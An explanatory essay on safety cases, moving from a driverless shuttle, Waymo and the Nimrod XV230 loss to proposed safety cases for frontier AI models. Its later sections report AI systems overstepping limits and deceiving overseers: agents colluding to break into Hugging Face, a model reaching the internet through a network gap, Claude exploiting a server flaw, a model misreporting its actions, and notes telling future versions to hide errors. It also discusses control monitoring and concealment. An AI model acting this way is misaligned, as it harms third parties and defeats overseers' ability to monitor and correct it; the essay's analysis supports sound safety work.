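Engineers in several industries must write down the argument that connects their test results to a conclusion about safety. This document, called a safety case, has four elements. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the doors never open while the shuttle is moving". Evidence is anything the developer offers to support a claim, including test reports, design analyses, mathematical proofs and operating records. The argument is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. The context is the set of conditions in which the claim applies.

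A full safety case is a tree of claims. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Engineers break it into narrower and narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. They often draw the tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which uses different shapes for claims, arguments, evidence and context.

In *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, Jackson sets three conditions for a good case. An outsider must be able to check it with much less effort than it took to build. It must have no gaps that the checker has to fill with her own expertise, so the developer has to state every assumption that the case doesn't justify. And each step must be sound, which rules out, for example, concluding from a sample of tests that a program is always correct. Jackson compares such a case to a formal proof, which is hard to construct but easy to check. The comparison slightly overstates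 how easy a case is to check, because a computer can check a formal proof, while a person has to judge whether the search for hazards was thorough enough.

### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a university wants to run a driverless shuttle between its library and the railway station. The top claim is that the shuttle is acceptably safe for this use. The context is a two-kilometre route, a top speed of 20 km/h, daylight, and no snow or ice. "Acceptably safe" means that the developer has reduced the risk from every significant hazard to a level agreed in advance with the university.

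The developer argues hazard by hazard.

| Hazard | Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is in the shuttle's path | The shuttle stops for anyone at least 8 metres ahead | It can stop within 8 metres, and its sensors detect people from 15 metres | Brake tests, and sensor trials with dummies |
| The doors open while the shuttle is moving | The doors stay locked until the shuttle has stopped | The software unlocks them only when the wheel sensors read zero | A formal proof about the locking software, and 500 test stops |
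| The brakes fail | A second brake stops the shuttle | The two brakes share no parts | A design analysis, and tests with each brake disabled |

The 8-metre figure assumes that the shuttle takes half a second to react and then brakes at 3 metres per second squared. Somebody may step out closer than that, so the developer has to argue that such collisions will be rare enough, or mild enough at this speed, to accept. The developer also needs to claim that the table omits no significant hazard. No test can settle that claim, but accident reports from similar shuttles and interviews with local bus drivers could support it.

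A reviewer now raises a defeater against the claim about the doors. If the shuttle brakes hard on wet leaves, its wheels may lock while it keeps sliding. The wheel sensors would then read zero, and the software would unlock the doors of a moving vehicle. The formal proof is still valid, because it concerns the sensor reading rather than the shuttle's movement. The 500 test stops don't rule out this failure either, because they all took place on dry asphalt.

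Jackson describes a very similar case at Warsaw airport in 1993. An Airbus A320's software blocked reverse thrust unless the wheels were turning, to stop pilots from using it in the air. The aircraft aquaplaned on a wet runway, so its wheels didn't turn. The software blocked reverse thrust, as its specification required, and the aircraft ran off the end of the runway. Jackson thinks somebody might have caught the mistake if the requirement had been about the aircraft being on the ground instead of about wheel signals.

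The shuttle's developer answers the defeater by adding a radar that measures speed over the ground. The doors now unlock only if the radar and the wheel sensors both read zero. The developer repeats the stops on a wet, slippery surface. A faulty radar could now trap passengers inside a burning shuttle, so the developer also fits a manual release. The safety case records the objection, the changes and the new results, so an engineer who later wants to save money on the radar can find out why it is there.

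### From nuclear reactors to driverless cars

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method spread partly because people were dissatisfied with detailed rules. In the 1970s, a British committee on workplace safety found that such rules encouraged companies to comply without thinking, and were often out of date before or soon after they took effect (Graydon and Holloway, 2016, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*). Britain therefore began to make operators assess their own risks and justify their own precautions. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry under Lord Cullen led to compulsory safety cases for offshore installations, and the railways followed. Another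 reason for the approach, according to Kelly (2011), is that developers know more about their products than regulators do.

Most later authors use the definition of a safety case from the British Ministry of Defence's Defence Standard 00-56. It defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that is "compelling, comprehensible and valid" and shows that the system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Test reports alone don't meet this definition because they contain no argument. Feakins and colleagues stress that the developer should start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service.

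UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies almost the same definition to autonomous vehicles. The developer chooses its own measures and must argue that they are good enough. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and requires no particular road test. To make omissions less likely, it lists many things to consider, such as unusual road users, worn sensors, maintenance errors and what the car does after a crash. A developer may leave out many of these items if it explains why. Someone independent of the development team must assess the case.

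UL 4600 also requires developers to take measurements, once the vehicles are on the road, that could show a claim in the case is false. If the shuttle's developer claims that its sensors detect people from 15 metres, it should count how often they fail to do so. The standard's weakness is that two vehicles with very different crash rates could both conform, because an assessor checks whether the developer has justified its safety target, not whether the target matches anyone else's.

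Companies have begun to treat a completed safety case as a condition for launch. In early 2025, the self-driving truck company Aurora said its case for driverless trips between Dallas and Houston was 99% complete and that it wouldn't start the trips until the case was complete, Axios reported. The percentage presumably counts finished work and doesn't measure how dangerous the unfinished 1% might be, so Aurora was right to wait.

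### How Waymo approves a release

*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs its safety case. The top claim is the absence of unreasonable risk. Below it, Waymo divides hazards into those in the car's hardware and computing, those in how the car drives, and those in running the service, such as poor maintenance or bad advice from remote staff.

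For each method of assessment, the case includes two claims, that the criterion for passing is reasonable and that the method gives credible evidence that the software passes. In one method, for instance, Waymo simulates conflicts that other road users cause, and its software must do at least as well as its model of an attentive driver in each group of scenarios. The first claim is then that the model driver is a high enough standard, and the second is that the simulated results are reliable. Keeping the claims separate is useful because excellent test results can't make up for a criterion that is too lenient.

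Waymo writes its case in tables of ordinary prose instead of diagrams. Each table has columns for context, argument, evidence, limitations and counter-arguments. In the counter-arguments column, the writers have to name alternatives and explain why they rejected them.

The twelve criteria that Waymo published in 2025 form the branches of this case.

| Criterion | What Waymo's reviewers consider |
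|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| Verification and validation | Whether every requirement has passed its checks |
| Collision avoidance | Performance in conflicts that others cause |
| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles at each level of severity |
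| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and delays to other vehicles |
| Rules of the road | Compliance in tests and in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High severity | Situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
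| Risk management | Whether teams resolve remaining risks on time |
| Field safety | Problems that appear after release, and whether to suspend the service |

Waymo's managers weigh the twelve results by judgement rather than by formula because, Favarò and colleagues write, a single figure for all the risk in such a complex system is not currently achievable. The expert in charge of each method reports how the software did against targets Waymo set before the evaluation. A committee of senior staff then drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board decides. No criterion takes precedence over the others, although a single event has been enough to block a release.

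The board can also approve a release with restrictions. It may prohibit driving in dense fog, introduce the software in a few cars first, allow more miles in a city that Waymo knows well, or limit the fleet's total mileage. A mileage limit reduces the harm the fleet can do if the predicted crash rate is wrong, though it doesn't make any one trip safer.

Waymo (2025) claims that no autonomous vehicle company had shared this level of detail about its safety processes before. Setting targets before an evaluation is also good practice, since it stops managers from moving a target after a disappointing result. But Waymo has published neither the targets nor the safety case itself, so outsiders can't check how it applies the criteria. For example, its cars illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin, even though compliance with traffic rules is one of the twelve criteria. The public can't tell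 whether Waymo's tests missed this situation or its target allowed some violations.

### Nimrod XV230

A safety case can fail completely even when it is long, expensive and approved by everybody concerned. On 2 September 2006 a British reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Leaking fuel had reached a pipe low in the fuselage that carried air at about 400°C. The crew couldn't get to the fire, and that part of the aircraft had no automatic system to put it out.

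BAE Systems, working with the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team, had finished a safety case for the aircraft only 18 months earlier. The defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The case concluded that the Nimrod was acceptably safe to fly, supposedly because engineers had identified its hazards and dealt with them. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry and wrote *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that they hadn't. In a later speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), he said that some 40% of the risks were still open or not properly reduced, including the fatal one. The "completed" case was handed over during a PowerPoint presentation, and the ministry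 signed it off.

A reader could have refuted this argument by counting the unresolved hazards, without understanding aircraft fires. If the top claim depends on engineers having dealt with every hazard, and they haven't dealt with 40% of them, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Haddon-Cave attributed the failure to "a widespread assumption by those involved that the Nimrod was 'safe anyway'". The aircraft had flown successfully for 30 years, so the people who wrote and approved the safety case believed they were documenting an aircraft they already knew to be safe. They saw little reason to look for dangers or to worry about the ones they left unresolved.

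A 30-year record is some evidence of safety, but much weaker evidence than they believed. A hazard that destroys one aircraft in the fleet every 30 years on average still has a 37% chance of destroying none in a given 30 years. The Nimrod had also changed during that time. Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989 that all contributed to the loss, the last of them a modification for in-flight refuelling. By the early 2000s the fleet was old and flying more demanding missions. Nimrods had also leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, which was a warning, but engineers had come to regard the leaks as normal.

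The engineers and aircrew at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, were well placed to know about leaks, but none of them had any part in the safety case and very few knew it existed. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general were too long and obscure, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors tended to check whether the writers had followed the process rather than whether the case was any good. A former railway inspector had made the same complaint to Lord Cullen's inquiry into the 1999 train crash that killed 31 people at Ladbroke Grove in London, saying that auditors followed paper trails and seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

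Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" when people use them properly. The review concluded that a careful one would have found the fire risk and prevented the crash. He recommended shorter documents, written by the people who operate and maintain the equipment, and proposed renaming them "risk cases" to make clear that they were about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry rejected the new name.

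### Do safety cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks the method is at fault as well as how people use it. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) argues that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Because engineers already try to build safe systems, she thinks a safety specialist adds most by trying to show that the system is unsafe. Someone trying to show that the shuttle's doors are safe might run another 500 test stops, while someone trying to show that they are unsafe would ask how they could open in motion, and might think of sliding wheels.

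Leveson also suspects that a regulator who reads a developer's argument starts to think like the developer. In *The Next Accident Awaits*, a 2014 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin of Bielefeld University asked why the people who certify civil airliners don't then suffer badly from the same bias. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, another discussion on the list, knew of companies that present the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and in industries that require safety cases. He had seen no systematic bias in how assessors approached safety-case work.

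This is one person's experience, and it suggests at most that safety cases are no worse than the alternatives. Assessors in both systems could be biased. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research which found that a safety case without confirmation bias is extremely hard or even impossible to produce. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who largely work on safety cases themselves, accept that this objection is credible. They reject as untrue another criticism, that companies write safety cases only after development is over.

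Waymo added its columns for limitations and counter-arguments in response to Leveson. They should help, but a writer who believes in the system can fill the counter-arguments column with objections that are easy to dismiss.

Even without bias, authors make mistakes in reasoning. William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues examined safety cases for real systems in 2006 and found fallacies in them. They listed common ones for authors and reviewers to look for, including circular reasoning and the omission of important evidence. It would be circular to argue that the shuttle's sensors are reliable because its safety record is good, and that its record will stay good because the sensors are reliable. This is easy to see in a table like the one for the shuttle, but in a document of several hundred pages the two halves of the argument may be far apart.

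Critics and supporters also have little evidence on whether safety cases reduce accidents. Habli and colleagues point out that nobody has established whether most safety activities, including the alternatives to safety cases, work or are worth their cost. A study would be difficult because serious accidents are rare, most safety cases are confidential, and governments have often introduced safety cases after a disaster, together with new equipment, training and inspections. If accidents then fall, nobody can tell how much the safety cases contributed. The Nimrod crash shows that a bad case can give dangerous reassurance, but one crash can't show how often this happens or how many crashes good cases have prevented.

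### Putting a number on confidence

A regulator who has read a safety case still has to decide whether it is convincing enough. Several groups of researchers have proposed ways to calculate how convincing a case is. An assessor usually scores each piece of evidence, and a formula combines the scores into a figure for the top claim.

Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, examined twelve of these methods. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then made small changes to see whether the results still made sense. For nine of the twelve, they found cases where the method produced an implausible result.

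One method scores a claim by combining how strongly each piece of evidence supports it, how strongly the evidence counts against it, and how uncertain the assessor is. Graydon and Holloway applied this method to a system with 21 hazards and good evidence about all of them, and the top claim got a support score of 0.80. When they replaced the evidence for one hazard with evidence that scored only 0.05 for the claim and 0.90 against it, the top score fell only to 0.77, which still counts as acceptable. The good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the evidence against this one, so an assessor using the method would have approved an aircraft with a hazard like the Nimrod's hot pipe.

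Next, they merged 19 of the well-controlled hazards into a single, broader one. The score fell from 0.77 to 0.08, although the system and the evidence stayed the same. How finely analysts divide up hazards is largely a matter of taste, so it shouldn't decide whether a system is safe enough. Two versions of a safety case may also get very different scores just because someone reorganised the list of hazards.

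Another method calculates confidence with a network of linked probabilities. In its inventors' example, the assessor is 85% confident that the developer has found all the hazards, and the method gives 89% confidence that the system is safe. When Graydon and Holloway changed the 85% to 0.1%, the method still gave 86% confidence that the system is safe.

A third method assesses how often failures happen separately from how severe they are, then combines the two. Graydon and Holloway compared a system whose common failures are trivial and whose catastrophic failures are extremely rare with one whose common failures are catastrophic. The second system has at least 100,000 times the risk of the first, but the method rated them the same because it had separated each failure's probability from its severity.

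The methods may work well on less extreme cases, but Graydon and Holloway found almost no evidence that they do. One method's inventors had tested it on 31 master's students, and its results differed from the students' judgements by about as much as those judgements differed when the students repeated the task. Another method's inventors had asked 21 safety experts whether it would make assessments more accurate, and 13 agreed. Neither result shows that systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Few of the papers specify what score would be high enough to approve a system.

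Graydon and Holloway argue that the inventors of a scoring method must show that different assessors get similar results and that systems with lower scores have more accidents. Until then, a score of 0.77 may be more misleading than an assessor's opinion in words, because it looks like a measurement. They don't claim that the underlying theories of probability are wrong, or that no such method could work.

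### Deductive steps and the search for defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby's Assurance 2.0 responds to these problems by making the argument stricter. Every step above the level of evidence has to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims are true, the claim above them must be true as well. To meet this standard, the shuttle's case needs an explicit claim that the developer has found all the significant hazards, because controlling three hazards doesn't make a shuttle safe if there is a fourth. It also needs a claim that the hazards don't make one another worse, for instance by happening at the same time.

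These additions let a reviewer see what the conclusion depends on, though they don't make the shuttle safer. Applying the same rule to the Nimrod safety case would have exposed its flaw, because nobody can deduce that an aircraft is safe from a list on which 40% of the risks are open.

Evidence can't support a claim deductively, because a system may pass every test and still be unsafe. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This can be written as a ratio:

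P(evidence, if the claim is true) / P(evidence, if the claim is false)

The shuttle's doors would almost certainly stay locked during 500 stops on dry asphalt whether the design were sound or had the fault with sliding wheels, because wheels rarely slide on dry asphalt. The ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, so the 500 stops are almost no evidence against this fault. Suppose the faulty design would open the doors in one slide out of ten. Its probability of passing 50 slides on a wet surface would be 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, while a sound design would almost certainly pass. The ratio is now about 200, so these 50 tests are far more informative about the fault than the 500 stops.

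To calculate such a ratio, the authors have to describe how the claim could be false, which is close to what Leveson wants. They also have to search systematically for defeaters and record each one, including those they have answered. They may stop when they believe nothing they are likely to learn would change the decision.

The weak point of a deductive safety argument is the premise that there are no other significant hazards. All doubt about unknown hazards moves into that premise, and authors who already think their system is safe will find it easy to accept. If the system faces a heavy tail of rare hazards, even careful authors can't know that they have found enough of them. No study has yet shown that deductive safety cases lead to fewer accidents than other safety cases.

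Independent reviewers can challenge a premise in a safety case that its writers find obvious. At Waymo, people who did not develop the company's methods write the safety case. The owners of those methods are asked to correct factual errors, and then another internal reviewer looks for bias. Gatik, which runs driverless delivery trucks, went further and hired an outside auditor to check parts of its case, according to Axios. An outside auditor has less reason to please the developer's managers, though the developer still pays for the audit.

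Formal independence isn't enough, because the Nimrod safety case had an independent adviser too. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* notes the review's finding that neither QinetiQ nor the ministry asked "intelligent questions". *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists American legal scholar Rena Steinzor's related criticism that the value of safety cases depends on the regulatory culture around them. Reviewers need enough time, technical knowledge and access to the system to find defeaters themselves, and enough authority to delay the launch when they do.

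A successful defeater doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. As another message in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* points out, some systems turn out to be acceptably safe even though the arguments for their safety are seriously flawed. Even with the original sensors, the shuttle's doors might never have opened on wet leaves, but the developer would have had no good reason to promise the university that they wouldn't.

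## Safety cases for frontier AI models

The shuttle's developer could list most of its hazards in advance because engineers know what doors and brakes do, but a company that trains a frontier AI model learns much of what the model can do only after training it. Marie Buhl and colleagues nevertheless argued in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that such a company should be able to explain why its system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning it doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. They proposed safety cases as one way to do this, noting that nuclear power, aviation and other industries use them.

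*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes what a safety case for a frontier AI model could contain. It covers only catastrophes, for example thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. A safety case, as defined there, has to show that the probability of a catastrophe during a set period of use is below some threshold, such as 0.1%.

The developer first describes the whole system it wants to deploy, including the people who review flagged answers. It then replaces the vague claim "no catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) leaving the company's servers. Next, it justifies its assumptions about the setting. It then argues that no part of the system could cause one of these outcomes alone, and that the parts couldn't cause one together. The last step is important for AI because a company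 may run millions of copies of a model at once.

### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments for a model's safety into four kinds. An inability argument is that the model couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even on an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. A control argument is that measures outside the model, such as monitoring, would stop it from causing the harm. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but won't, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument is that AI advisers at least as credible as human experts judge the model to be safe.

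Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move through these arguments in that order as models become more powerful, and each is harder to support than the one before. To show that a model is trustworthy, a developer has to account for inputs too rare to come up in testing, and for users who together try much harder than the testers to make the model misbehave. The developer could argue that the model would cause a catastrophe only if it were deliberately waiting for a good opportunity, and then show that it isn't waiting. Another approach is to examine the model's internal activity to see whether it represents its own actions as harmful. Clymer and colleagues think both approaches will probably need fundamental research advances.

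A developer that defers to AI advisers still faces this difficulty, because it first needs a trustworthiness argument for the advisers. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 example arguments on how practical they are, how much confidence they could give and whether they would still work for very powerful models. None received the top rating on all three.

### An inability argument in full

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has used the components that Clymer and colleagues described to build a template for inability arguments about cyberattacks. An invented example shows how such an argument works.

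Suppose a developer claims that its model, even with its safeguards switched off, can't enable a person with basic programming skills to shut down a hospital's computer network. A red team, which plays the attacker, works out how someone might try. Every strategy it finds has three stages: getting into the network, gaining administrator rights, and spreading to the critical machines.

The developer can't attack a real hospital, so the red team designs a proxy task for each stage, which is an exercise on a simulated network. Each exercise should be easier than the real stage, so that a model that fails it would also fail in a real attack. The model passes the first exercise but fails the second in all 300 attempts. An attack needs all three stages, so reliably failing one of them is enough for the argument.

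The failures show inability only if the model performed as well as it could. To check this, the developer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on examples of people completing the task, then tests it again. Clymer and colleagues consider this the gold standard for revealing hidden abilities. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it can't do the task, at least by the methods in the examples. The developer also has to argue that the model will remain unable to do the task while in use, for instance by repeating the tests after each update.

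If a model fails at a task in all 300 test attempts, the failure-free bound establishes with 95% confidence only that its success rate is below about 1%. At a 1% success rate, an attacker who could let the model try 500 times would almost certainly succeed. The developer therefore needs either a much longer test or a reason why an attacker couldn't make that many attempts unnoticed.

The argument is weakest where it generalizes from the red team's strategies to everyone else's. Clymer and colleagues single out this step as hard to justify because a red team is unlikely to think of every strategy. Attackers can also connect the model to other software, called scaffolding, which might split a task into small pieces or check the model's work. The developer can only argue that its red team is "sufficiently competitive" with real attackers and say that it will reassess the model if scaffolding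 improves. A single new strategy that skips the second stage would defeat the argument, even though every test result would still be correct.

It has become hard to argue that the strongest models are broadly incapable of cyberattacks. Help Net Security reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities in one of Anthropic's tests. Anthropic blocks high-risk cybersecurity requests in Fable 5.2, the widely available version of the same model, so its safety case for cyberattacks now depends on those safeguards.

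Anthropic still makes an inability argument about new biological and chemical weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi quotes results from an exercise in which expert teams had 16 hours to work on a difficult problem with help from Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken the teams 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for the earlier Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no team's plan has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model was often wrong about which technical details mattered. Anthropic concluded that the model can't yet replace rare experts. thezvi agrees, but wants to know what higher number would have changed the conclusion.

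### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, now in its third version, is the company's own set of rules for managing catastrophic risks. Under this policy, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The August 2026 report has much in common with a safety case. Its chapter on misalignment, where a model pursues aims or behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, makes eight claims.

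| | Claim, in simplified form | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from misalignment that Anthropic knows about | Low |
| 3 | The models have severe misalignment that is pervasive and that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| 4 | Expected harm from severe, unnoticed misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
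| 5 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would mitigate catastrophic harm from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | The report considers enough of the ways in which harm could happen | Sufficient |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose | Low |

The argument depends heavily on the third claim, because the sixth provides only limited assurance. Anthropic considers it only somewhat likely that its safeguards would help if a model had pervasive misalignment that nobody had noticed.

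Anthropic supports the third claim with its experience with earlier models and deliberately adversarial training processes, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. Each of these alone supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent.

Suppose a reader starts by giving such misalignment a 20% chance, and each of the four kinds of evidence is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is sound as if it is misaligned. If the four are independent, the chance falls to about 0.3%. But if one cause could make them all misleading, together they may be worth no more than one of them, which would lower the chance only to about 8%. For example, a model that was good at hiding its aims could pass the alignment tests, and if earlier models had also hidden their aims, Anthropic's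 experience with them would look reassuring too. Redundant software can also fail from a shared cause.

Anthropic acknowledges other limitations besides evaluation awareness. Its models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes, and their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which is a small step towards a deference argument. Claude's approval would be weak evidence that Claude models don't hide their aims, but a valid criticism from it would still be useful.

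In the September system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It cited greater uncertainty after it disclosed incidents in which its models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, in the card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and referred to the August report for the reasons. Changing the rating when the evidence changes is healthier than the complacency behind the Nimrod case, but a reader can't tell whether "low" means one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand.

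Mythos 5.2, released in November, is also rated "low". Anthropic supports its assessment with monitoring during training, reviews of transcripts from internal use, external tests and tools for studying the model's internal activity. AISI, Frontier Design and METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, tested the underlying model before release.

Some of the new evidence weakens the first of the eight claims. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, a Macedonian news article, quotes the card as reporting that Mythos 5.2 was better at concealment than earlier Claude models in several tests, especially when its reasoning was hidden from oversight. Anthropic replies that the model still did badly enough on its new tests of covert action to support claims that rely on catching harmful behaviour. That may well be right for this model, but if the ability to conceal keeps growing,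 the argument will eventually no longer hold, and a limit set in advance would show when that point is reached.

The second claim, about known misalignment, must also account for new cases. In October, Anthropic described Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have. The company judged that these cases had minimal impact, which gives some support for "low", though an average over mild incidents is weak evidence about a rare severe one.

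thezvi tentatively agrees with the misalignment rating, but disputes Anthropic's finding on a different risk, that AI speeds up AI research dangerously. In the Opus 5.5 card, Anthropic had relied partly on seeing no sustained doubling of its pace of development because of AI. METR then estimated a speed-up of about 1.9 times inside Anthropic, and possibly as much as 3. That estimate concerns a different internal model of similar ability, so it doesn't refute the finding for Mythos 5.2. But nobody can confidently claim to be below 2 on the basis of an estimate of 1.9 that might be 3.

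### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. A safety case that considered each agent alone would have missed this. Clymer and colleagues include a separate step for interactions between agents to address this kind of risk.

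The attack also happened during testing, so a safety case that OpenAI prepared for a product's release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May, covers the company's externally deployed models, but it covers models used internally only in some cases.

In September, a model in training got limited internet access through a gap in OpenAI's network settings. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from IT之家. OpenAI also cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

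On 28 September, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI calls a full safety case "an aspirational north star" and offers guidelines for getting closer to one.

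Many of the guidelines concern training. Developers should check the training data and the automated graders that assign rewards, so that a model doesn't learn to get high scores by cheating. Graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, since a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to disguise its reasoning. Developers should use partly trained models to attack their own sandboxes, and keep transcripts that nobody can alter. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines don't cover a model's use after training, inside or outside the company.

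IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that, under the guidelines, reviewers of the safety case include the head of the research team, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each should have a veto that can stop a run. The run should also pause automatically if nobody responds in time to a serious alert.

These are good precautions, but a list of them isn't an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thinks that a developer who followed all of them would be far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't have a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He would also count every attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it. That seems right, because a blocked attempt is evidence against the AI's trustworthiness even when it is also evidence that the safeguards work.

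In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* extended the approach to later stages. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use inside the company, and another before its release. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that a sandbox alone can't contain a very capable model. It has removed live internet access from the environments where it trains frontier models, and built a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

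OpenAI went further on 30 November, proposing that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with evidence that they can reliably monitor what a model does, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January to meet a higher safety standard, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants risk assessments before training to become mandatory.

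### The outside assessors

A company that writes its own safety case has an incentive to find it convincing. In November, OpenAI arranged for four organisations to examine parts of its work from the inside. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will judge the quality and coverage of the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

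Apollo Research has the task closest to reviewing a safety case. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, in which a model covertly works against its developers' intentions:

- Training did not give the models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong evaluations and red teams do not bring out subversion.
- The models have not attempted subversion during use inside OpenAI.
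- If a model did engage in subversion, its reasoning would be detectable.

The second and third claims depend on the fourth, because clean test results and a clean record of internal use would show much less if a model could plan subversion without leaving traces. The first claim may be the hardest to establish, because reviewers would have to work out what behaviour a very large number of rewards encouraged. A counterexample is easier to recognise. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has reported that during training its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from the user.

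Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI may remove confidential information from the reports, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but may not remove information merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Readers may still see a conclusion with little of the evidence for it, which would not meet Jackson's condition that an outsider should be able to check a safety case.

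Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four outside groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI responds that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators over time.

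The missing messages matter most for the third claim, because employees who notice a model behaving oddly are likely to mention it to a colleague long before anyone files a report. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four groups will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Much of the September document consists of such practices, so outsiders would still have to take OpenAI's word that it follows them.

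### The objection from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the field that developed safety cases, doubt that the AI versions should be called safety cases. Buhl, Clymer and their colleagues justify the method by its use in other industries. Feakins and colleagues argue that this justification fails if AI developers drop the techniques those industries rely on.

Some critics of current AI safety cases object most to their focus on the finished model. They argue that an airliner is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Most AI safety cases, they say, rely on the developer having tested the model at the end and found nothing wrong. They think a proper case would also cover earlier decisions, such as the choice of training data and type of model.

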